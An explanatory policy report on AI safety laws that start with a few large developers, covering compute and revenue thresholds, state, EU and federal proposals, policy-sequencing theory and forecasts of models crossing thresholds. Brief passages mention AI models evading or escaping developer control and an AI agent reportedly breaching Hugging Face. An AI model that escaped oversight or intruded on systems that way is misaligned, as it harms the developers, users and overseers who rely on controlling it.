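# Phasing in mandatory AI safety regimes from a narrow initial scope

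## What phased coverage means and which AI laws start small

AI safety laws require developers of advanced AI models to manage the dangers those models pose and to report on them to the public or the government. The first binding ones date from the mid-2020s, and most apply to very few companies. According to National Law Review, the law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 "likely covers only a handful of the largest foundation-model developers", meaning the companies that build the large general models on which other products run. Legislators selected these companies by how much computation they use to train a model and by their annual revenue.

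Many supporters regard the narrow start as a first step and expect the same duties to reach more developers later. For this to work, the law has to be extended to those developers at some point, and the wider coverage has to survive the next recession, lawsuit or change of government.

Coverage can widen when companies grow past a fixed threshold, when the original law schedules later expansions or lets an agency change the threshold, or when the legislature passes a new law. The legislature can also leave coverage unchanged for decades, or reverse an expansion it has already enacted. AI laws are too new to show which of these is usual. California's, the first of the American state laws on advanced models, took effect only on 1 January 2026. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from older mandatory programmes in fields such as pollution control, chemicals, finance, employment, aviation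 and cybersecurity.

### Widening, adding and delaying

People use "phase-in" for three different changes to a law. The law can widen its coverage, so that more developers or models fall under the same duties. It can add duties for developers it already covers. It can also delay the dates when duties take effect, without changing the duties or which developers they apply to.

Phased duties are easy to confuse with phased coverage. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 phases in duties over two start dates, but its schedule does not bring in any more companies at the second. On 1 January 2027, developers in scope must begin filing annual statements about their ownership and contacts, and a ban on material misstatements about catastrophic risk takes effect. The heavier duties start a year later, when developers must publish a safety framework, undergo yearly independent audits and report serious incidents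 within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

State laws also became steadily stricter from California's in 2025 to Illinois's in 2026, but the definition of who has to comply did not change. Illinois was the first state to require annual third-party audits of safety practices, as National Law Review notes.

California's next changes may also mainly add duties for companies it already covers. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for strengthening the state's framework, which Random Lengths News summarised in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Most of them would add duties: independent testing through training and deployment, broader incident reporting, and verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state would also gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model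 designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations also say the state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". This would greatly widen the scope if "all" means every company that builds AI, but would leave it unchanged if "all" means every company already under the state's frontier law.

Delay is the easiest of the three to recognise, as when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. It is harder to recognise when it applies only to some parties. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of newer models had no grace period. The number of models covered by duties in force will therefore rise on 2 August 2027 without any new decision. Since a later start for one group widens coverage in practice, it makes sense to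 count it as a widening, unlike a later start for everybody.

Judging whether phase-in works requires distinguishing between adding duties and covering more developers. Nearly every regulatory programme adds duties over time, so if added duties count as phase-in, phase-in will nearly always seem to work. But requiring an extra report from a large developer does not make a smaller competitor just outside the law's scope any safer.

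### What counts as a widening that lasts

A law's scope is the set of developers, models or systems on which it places duties. Its threshold is the number or test that decides what belongs to that set. Either can change while the other stays the same. If the threshold stays fixed while the industry grows, scope widens. If a legislature raises the threshold as fast as the industry grows, the same few companies remain in scope.

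From here on, a widening is called durable if it took legal effect and was still in force five years later without suspension or reversal. This excludes announcements, failed bills, and later steps that lawmakers cancelled before they took effect. It also excludes a widening that a court or an agency suspended during those five years, even if it was later reinstated. The five-year cutoff is a convention. It is usually long enough to include an election, but a widening that a legislature repealed in year six would still count as durable.

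It is too early to judge anything younger, including every existing AI law. Even if California had extended its frontier law to more companies on the day it took effect, the extension could not qualify until 1 January 2031.

### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Most of the thresholds in AI safety laws count arithmetic. An AI model of the current kind is a very large mathematical formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a developer feeds in text or other data in small pieces called tokens. For each piece the computer calculates the model's prediction, measures the error, and works out how to nudge the parameters so that the error shrinks. All this comes down to additions and multiplications. One such step, carried out on numbers with a decimal point, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps that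 went into the model. It is an amount, like litres of fuel burned on a journey. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed.)

Engineers estimate the total for a standard language model with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the computer works out the correction. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13), or about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold in the American state laws. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. For models that use only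 some of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only the parameters in use.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for a good AI processor of the early 2020s, would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. About 29,000 such chips could do it in 100 days. At an illustrative rent of two dollars per chip per hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

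Legislators like this measure partly because developers can calculate it in advance. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of data, so it can work out before training starts whether the run will cross the threshold. The state laws rely on this, since their definition covers a company that has begun to train a model above 10^26 operations, even if it hasn't finished. By contrast, nobody can test what a model can do until the model exists. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, though the link is loose, and the dangers that worry legislators come with capability.

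Those dangers are hard to write directly into a threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Nobody can measure the probability of such an event for a model that does not exist yet, but a count of operations is available, and two honest engineers will arrive at about the same figure.

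Legislators use revenue thresholds to find companies that can afford auditors and compliance staff and, more roughly, companies whose products many people use. But revenue carries almost no information about how dangerous a model is. A young laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales may train a model as powerful as anyone's and still fall below the threshold.

A law can also set its scope in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system to slow down or stop. As Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply where training costs more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and an operator earned at least $500 million from the system the year before. It would cover only systems offered to other parties. Its sponsors introduced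 it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, so a test based on sales can miss the kind of system that prompted the bill.

### The laws in force or on the way in December 2026

California's SB 53, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state amended it in March 2026; Illinois followed in July. All three laws sort developers in the same two steps. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and has some duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in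 annual gross revenue, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties fall on it.

| Law | Threshold | Developers in scope, roughly | Start dates | Who can change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | A handful of the largest developers | 1 January 2026 | The Legislature, with advice from a yearly state review |
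| New York RAISE Act | The same two numbers | Largely the same handful | January 2027 | The Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two numbers | Largely the same handful | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements; 1 January 2028 for the heavier duties | The General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A general test of capability; Commission guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as an indication | Many model developers, including mid-sized ones | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | EU legislators; the Commission's guidelines interpret the test |
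| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developers of the most capable models, a larger group than in the states | The same dates | The Commission, by delegated act |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP for the safety duties; separate tests for generative and "high-impact" AI | Very few developers for the safety duties; many businesses for the rest | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year | The government, by presidential decree, for the compute line |

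Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives the same sequence of state start dates and adds Connecticut, which has passed narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

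The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and it also works differently. The state laws set a fixed cutoff at 10^26 operations, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 to train does not make its developer a frontier developer, however dangerous it turns out to be. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is only presumed to be covered. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's annotated copy of the provision, makes high-impact capabilities the legal test and allows them to be established with technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The EU can therefore extend coverage one model at a time without changing the threshold.

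The EU also has no revenue test at this level, so a start-up with a large enough model is covered just as Google is. The EU classifies models, while the American laws classify companies, which affects any count of coverage. A developer that releases five models above 10^25 FLOP adds five to the EU total, but a company that trains five models above 10^26 FLOP counts as one frontier developer under California's or New York's law.

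South Korea's law fits the pattern only in part. Its safety duties apply to very few models, but it also requires businesses to label AI-generated content and regulates AI in areas such as medicine and lending, whatever the model's size. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, similarly put duties on developers and deployers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Laws based on type of use can be broad from the start and have little need to expand later to reach small firms, though they may miss the most capable models if nobody uses those models for a listed purpose.

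The American state laws and the EU's systemic-risk rules are the clearest cases of starting small. According to National Law Review, the Illinois law will probably cover more developers even if legislators do nothing, because cheaper computing and larger models may push more of them above the threshold of 10^26 training operations. But the main duties, including audits, would still apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

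### The federal proposals

No general US federal statute places comparable duties on frontier developers. Three serious proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. All three target the most advanced models and would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict and would set no binding federal safety standards.

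Their sponsors have described the scope mostly in words rather than numbers. The SAFE draft's announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to frontier models and frontier labs but gives no number, and Jacobs promises a bill "built to adapt as the technology changes". Schiff's office speaks of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. These descriptions show that all three would start with a small group of companies, but not which companies would be in it.

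The original July version of the FRONTIER Act did set numerical thresholds, and they were more elaborate than the states'. Any company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have been a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had to have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. For a very large one, the thresholds were more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These amounts included affiliates and were measured over the previous 36 months. Each tier carried the duties of the tiers below it. Only very large developers would have had to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body that judges whether a company has its risks under control.

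The spending test partly closes the gap in the state laws. A laboratory with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in development costs would have counted as large under the July bill, but would not under California's law. It is unclear whether the revision keeps these figures. Trahan published a summary of it on 19 November, but according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill text was still unpublished a week later.

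The July version, written with the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind, would also have barred states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed in its present form, a developer might have to check whether it met a federal threshold and several state ones, and states could still try to cover smaller companies.

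## The case for starting with a few developers, and the case against

Supporters of a narrow first law usually give several reasons at once, but each needs its own evidence. For example, someone can agree that the worst dangers come from a few models and still doubt that a law covering only their developers will ever expand to cover others.

### Why start with so few

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the argument about risk in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They proposed special rules for frontier models, meaning broadly capable models that could seriously endanger the public, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Such models may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, are hard to protect from misuse once widely available, and can spread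 quickly beyond the developer's control. The definition covers models that *could* be dangerous, because precautions such as testing have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. The white paper suggested initially identifying these models by their very large training compute, and expected the scope to change as evidence came in. This argument supports a compute threshold but gives no reason to add a revenue test.

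Another reason to start with a few developers is that a new regulator has few staff and knows little about the companies. Ten inspectors could read five developers' safety frameworks closely, question their engineers and follow up every incident. With 500 developers, they could do little more than confirm that each had filed its documents. The EU's emissions trading scheme, which makes polluters hold a permit for each tonne they emit, ran into this problem when it began in 2005. Governments lacked data on individual firms' emissions and had no experience of running a registry, but officials learned quickly during a pilot phase, as Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle found in *Starting low, reaching high?* (2020). However, the scheme began with loose limits on many plants, so it is better evidence for starting with lenient rules than for starting with few companies.

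The state can also use early reports to decide what to require later. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes this a large part of its defence of SB 53. Experts have not agreed on standards for dangerous model behaviour, so the think tank prefers a law that collects information first. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives. But reports from the largest developers are mostly informative about those developers, and will be of little help in deciding whether a company with 40 employees needs the same audit.

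The main reason to exempt small firms is that much of the cost of a safety framework or an audit is the same whatever the size of the company. A compliance cost of $1 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 10% for one with $10 million.

Finally, a narrow law should face less opposition. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 and signed the less demanding SB 53 a year later. The policy researcher Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that SB 1047's opponents ranged from academics who favour open-source AI to companies outside the leading group, and that most kept opposing it even after its sponsors made concessions. Exempting such groups gives them less reason to organise. But SB 53 also required less of the companies it did cover, relying on disclosure and incident reports, so we can't use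 California's experience to separate the effect of covering few developers from the effect of light duties.

### How a first step could make the next one easier

These reasons for starting narrow don't explain why coverage would widen later. The most developed explanation comes from climate policy. Many economists think a carbon price is the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have struggled to pass carbon prices that are high and broad. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) argue that governments can reach such prices by passing easier policies first, provided these weaken the barriers to stricter ones. They call this sequencing. A policy "ratchets up" when it becomes stricter and "ratchets out" when it extends to more sectors, issues or places, which is the climate equivalent of widening an AI regime's scope.

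In their model, several barriers each limit how strict a policy can be, and the lowest limit decides the outcome. Suppose that, on a scale of ten, the public would tolerate the costs of a policy at level 8, officials could administer level 5, and organised opponents would block anything above 3. The government can then pass a policy at level 3. If that policy wins over enough opponents to raise the political limit to 7, the next policy can reach only level 5, because administration is now the lowest limit. A first step helps only if it raises the lowest limit without lowering another.

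Pahle and colleagues describe four kinds of barrier:

- **Cost.** Strict policies are expensive while clean technology is immature, and early subsidies can bring the price down. German solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. Its cost then fell steeply, which probably helped Germany adopt a goal of at least 80% renewable electricity by 2050. For AI, the equivalent would be cheaper compliance: once the largest developers have paid to work out how to audit a model, smaller ones might buy the method ready-made.
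- **Distribution.** The companies that would pay are organised, while the people who would benefit are scattered. A first policy can create an industry that profits from it, or buy off opponents with exemptions. California's renewable energy companies helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure against the state's climate law. Germany had exempted more than 2,100 companies from at least part of its renewables surcharge by 2016, and together they used about a quarter of the country's electricity.
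- **Institutions.** Agencies may lack expertise, and some decisions have to pass through bodies that can veto them. A first step can build on an agency that already does related work. California gave its climate programme to the Air Resources Board, which had regulated air pollution for decades.
- **Free riding.** A state that acts alone bears the cost while others share the benefit, and companies may move away. It can respond by getting others to copy it. Under US law other states may adopt California's stricter car standards, and federal standards have repeatedly followed.

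State AI laws have already spread by copying, but with the same narrow scope.

According to the theory, an exemption that helps a narrow law pass can also make it harder to pass a broader one later. Pahle and colleagues cite pollution rules that apply strict standards to new plants and spare old ones, an exemption that governments have found hard to undo. In their more hopeful example, the EU first gave power companies free emissions permits and later made them buy permits at auction.

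They say that to show sequencing has happened, a researcher must establish that a barrier existed, explain how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do. Their own cases, Germany and California, were among the world's most advanced on climate policy, so sequencing was most likely to turn up there.

### Testing the theory on carbon prices

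In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) looked for the pattern across many countries. They used a database of national climate policies that is reasonably complete for the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. Fifteen of these countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. The researchers sorted policies into eight types, such as regulation, subsidies, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing, and six sectors, including transport, buildings and industry.

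To find the usual order, they compared the types two at a time. For any types X and Y, they calculated:

share of cases with Y first = cases where Y was in place by the year before X arrived ÷ all cases where X arrived

They then swapped X and Y and compared the two shares. In the United States, for example, regulation came before voluntary agreements in three of the six sectors, and both arrived in the same year in the other three. The shares are therefore one half and zero, so regulation ranks earlier. Repeating this for all 28 pairs gives a full sequence.

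Carbon pricing came last in every sector and in 12 of the 15 countries. Countries that adopted it already had more climate policies than those that had not. When they introduced a carbon price, adopters had used an average of 29.5 of the 48 possible combinations of eight policy types and six sectors. Linsenmeier and colleagues matched each adopter with a randomly chosen country that had no carbon price at the time, repeated the draw 1,000 times, and found that adopters had used about 11 more combinations. Countries with more policies in place also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though this result was less robust.

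Sequencing could explain the pattern, but so could simpler explanations. Governments may adopt easy policies before hard ones even if the easy ones don't help the hard ones pass. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies to prepare for it, in which case the planned carbon price causes the subsidies. Some countries may also adopt more policies of every kind, which would help explain why the link between existing policies and carbon pricing weakened when the researchers controlled for national characteristics such as income and education. The researchers say the relationship is not necessarily causal.

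The sample has problems too. Five of the 15 adopters joined the EU's trading scheme through one joint decision. Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland taxed carbon early and are the countries most likely to have followed a different order, but they are missing because their data were incomplete. Several of the largest emitters had used a similar range of policies without then pricing carbon, so adopting many of the earlier policies does not guarantee that a country will price carbon.

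The main difficulty in applying the study to AI laws is that it concerns the order in which governments adopt *different* policies, such as solar subsidies followed by a carbon tax, rather than the extension of one law to more companies. The study by Leipprand and colleagues is more relevant because it follows two individual EU laws and counts wider scope as one form of greater strictness. It draws on documents and 19 interviews, and Germans are overrepresented among the interviewees.

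The two laws developed differently. Emissions trading started with low permit prices, which made alarming cost forecasts look wrong and gave reformers evidence that the scheme was too weak. Free permits gave companies a reason to bargain over their shares when they might otherwise have fought the whole system. Under the renewable energy law, national subsidy schemes became very expensive around the time of the financial crisis. Spain, the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria cut support sharply, and national governments became less willing to accept stricter EU rules. The EU later raised its overall target but dropped binding national ones. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but these suggest that an early step does more good if its costs stay predictable.

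### How laws create supporters and opponents

The political part of sequencing draws on policy feedback, an older idea that laws change the politics that comes after them. Pierson (1993) reviewed the early research in *When Effect Becomes Cause*. A law can give people money, authority or a reason to organise, and it can change how they understand a problem. For example, after Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, veterans organised to demand still better ones.

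Laws can mobilise opponents in the same way. Many US regulations of the early 1970s applied across industries, which made executives in different businesses more aware of what they had in common. This helped to create or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. The example favours a narrow start, since a law covering five AI developers gives an ordinary software company no reason to join them in opposition. But extending the law later to hundreds of firms could create the broad alliance that the narrow start avoided, and by then the first five would have years of experience in fighting the law.

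Later scholars have stressed that policies do not automatically build support. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, notes that policies sometimes generate opposition, and Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, add that some never take hold. A policy can undermine itself when it imposes losses that organised groups did not expect, when politicians exploit voters' dislike of those losses, or when its failures make people look for alternatives. Pierson wrote that the early research offered persuasive examples but could not show how common the effects it described were.

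An AI safety law would have some natural defenders. Auditors would gain customers if it covered more companies, the regulator's staff might want a larger remit, and companies already covered might want their competitors to face the same duties. The public is a less reliable ally, because the benefit of a safety law is mostly the accidents it prevents, which are hard to notice.

US Social Security expanded from a narrow start, but it is an imperfect precedent because so much depends on what a law gives people. The 1935 Act left out about half of workers, including farm labourers and domestic servants, according to DeWitt in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*. The programme now covers nearly all workers. Some historians blame racial prejudice for the exclusion of these two groups, while DeWitt attributes it to the difficulty of collecting taxes from their employers.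 If he is right, the government started narrow for the same practical reason that supporters of narrow AI laws give today. Congress ended both exclusions in the 1950s, according to SAMHSA, a US federal health agency.

Social Security is good evidence that a programme can start with half the people it will eventually cover and then grow, but a legal duty may not grow in the same way. The workers excluded from Social Security had a pension to gain by being included. The civil rights lawyer Charles Hamilton Houston complained that the law was like a sieve, with holes that let most Black workers fall through. Firms outside a safety law seldom ask to join, because joining would bring them audits and paperwork. Pressure to widen an AI law would have to come from others, such as the public, the regulator or covered competitors.

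### Objections to a narrow start

A narrow AI safety law may make a broader one harder to pass, because legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem and move on. American health insurance is a discouraging example. In 1965 Congress created public insurance for older people and some of the poor. Helping the groups that private insurers served worst weakened the case for covering everybody. Even though the people left out wanted coverage, not all of them got it.

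Leicht argued in December 2024 that the first campaigns for binding AI safety laws came too early, used up goodwill and left behind an organised opposition that would assemble faster next time. The laws imposed immediate costs to protect against dangers that people could not yet see. He would have put the effort into government AI safety institutes, which could build expertise and credibility before the next opportunity. He conceded that his argument is weaker if AI could become dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents as a warning.

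Defenders of starting narrow reply that a broader law could never have passed, so passing the narrow one gave nothing up. Events since 2024 partly support them. Three states passed laws after SB 1047 failed, so one defeat did not end the chance to legislate. But none of the later laws widened the scope, which is what the objection would predict.

A narrow law also risks false reassurance. People may assume that an "AI safety law" means somebody is checking AI products in general, when most of the duties apply to a handful of companies. Even the checks on those companies may be superficial. Reason Foundation, which supports SB 53, worries that the reports the law requires could become a formality, since large developers must file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed. The best answer in the literature is that visible failure can lead to reform, as low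 permit prices did in emissions trading. But permit prices were public, and AI safety has no comparable public number that would show a law was too weak.

Another objection is that regulation favours companies that can afford to comply. Pierson describes how regulators come to depend on an industry for information and skilled staff, which gives the industry more influence over the rules. The largest AI developers have a great deal of both. If they help write standards that suit their own laboratories, those standards may ruin a small company that has to meet them five years later. A revenue threshold spares small companies at first, but the objection applies again each time the law is widened. Lighter duties for newcomers would help, but would provide weaker protection from the models they build.

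Dangerous models may also fall just outside the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model without record amounts of compute. Their definition also left out specialised systems, even dangerous ones. They cited a drug-discovery program that identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for poisons. They proposed writing separate rules for specialised systems and refining the scope for general ones over time. That may be the right long-term plan, but expanding the rules later does nothing about a dangerous model that an exempt company releases in the meantime.

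## How a fixed threshold changes its own coverage

The coverage of a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations can change even if the legislature never changes the number. Companies train larger models every year, so more models cross the threshold. Engineers also learn to achieve the same abilities with less computation, so models as capable as those the legislators worried about begin to appear below it. Both changes are forms of drift, in which the people or risks a law covers change while its text stays the same.

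### Calculating when coverage will change

Suppose a developer's largest training run uses C operations, and its runs grow by a factor of g each year. After t years it will use C × g^t operations. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives:

years until the developer crosses the threshold = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

A developer that trains at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and quadruples the compute it uses per run every year will reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 in about 1.7 years (ln(10) ÷ ln(4)).

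Efficiency works the same way in reverse. If an ability takes K operations to produce today, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, it will take K ÷ a^t operations after t years. Therefore:

years until the ability is available below the threshold = ln(K ÷ T) ÷ ln(a)

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If K is that figure and requirements fall threefold each year, the same ability will take less than 10^26 operations after about 1.5 years (ln(5) ÷ ln(3)). From then on, a company could build a model as capable as Grok 4 without becoming a frontier developer under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

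### How fast the two rates are

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At that rate, the developer in the first example would reach 10^26 in 1.4 years.

Growth in training compute could slow soon. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose duration has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs stop being worth extending at about nine months, which leading developers would reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that source of growth, fivefold annual growth would fall to roughly 3.6-fold and the wait would lengthen to 1.8 years. But developers could compensate by using more chips.

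Estimates of efficiency gains vary far more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The most direct way to measure the rate is to pick a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check a more elaborate statistical model, and fits a line wherever it has at least three models. Lines through so few points can have almost any slope, and Ho mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research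 Institute (MIRI). That estimate is an average of the slopes for different levels of ability, using subjective weights.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a low figure by a different method. The price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The improvement is about threefold a year after restricting the data to open models, which limits the effect of competition on prices, and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But this measures the cost of using models, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost of training them.

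| Change | Yearly factor | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations | 4 | 1.7 years |
| | 5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.4 years |
| | 6 | 1.3 years |
| The compute needed to match Grok 4 falls from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 | 2 | 2.3 years |
| | 3 | 1.5 years |
| | 10 (Ho's best guess) | 8 months |
| | 60 (MIRI's estimate) | 5 months |

A single rate may also describe efficiency poorly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, as Ho reports, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If so, a small developer would benefit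 less from such discoveries than a leading laboratory, and dangerous abilities would fall below the threshold more slowly than the table suggests. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23.

Together, the two formulas show whether a company crosses the law's threshold before or after it matches Grok 4. Suppose a company trains at 10^25 operations and grows its runs fivefold each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the company's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it matches Grok 4 after ln(50) ÷ ln(15), or 1.4 years, which is also when it crosses 10^26. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it matches Grok 4 after one year, about five months before the law covers it. A company that keeps its runs at 9 × 10^25 never crosses the threshold, but at the tenfold rate it would match Grok 4 in about nine months.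 So the state laws might cover a fast-growing newcomer in time, but they would miss a company whose runs stopped growing just below the threshold.

### How many models will cross

Two groups published forecasts in spring 2025 of how many models would cross the existing thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing power available for AI and worked downwards:

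1. They projected that the total would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of one estimate of 3.4 and another of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, leaving the rest for running models and for experiments.
3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one.
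4. They drew models at random from each size group until they had used up its compute, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with different assumptions.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projected the compute used in the largest training run from how much developers would spend on hardware for it, how much computing each dollar would buy, and how long the run would last. It then estimated how many other models developers would release each year and how far their training compute would fall short of the largest. The central scenario continues existing trends, which means a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. Investment levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

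| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

The figures are running totals. The brackets show 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios for Epoch AI. The forecasts are close for 2025 and 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. The database includes models that are, for example, widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. It covers the largest models well but misses many smaller ones, so the forecasts will increasingly undercount models above 10^25 and 10^26 as the largest models move further past those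 thresholds. Epoch AI expects 10^26 to be an average amount of compute for a notable model by 2030.

Cheaper hardware alone would bring many developers over a fixed threshold. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If the amount of computing a dollar rents grew at the same rate for another five years, the run of 10^26 operations that cost about $140 million in the earlier example would cost about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up or a large university could afford.

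Coverage has already grown at a lower threshold, the 10^23 operations that the EU uses to identify general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found 11 models above it in 2020 and 81 in 2024.

### What the counts show so far

Epoch AI's list of individual models, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and mentions 22 more that might be. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year began at 32, so the count reached the bottom of the range about six months early. Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Adding Grok 4 makes three, which is the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025.

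More models may have crossed 10^26 unnoticed, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. When they don't, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. Its estimates for models with known compute were off by an average factor of 2.2. The list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so with an error of that size, its true compute could be above the states' threshold. Regulators have better information only if developers report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU, the UK and the US under its former executive order all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

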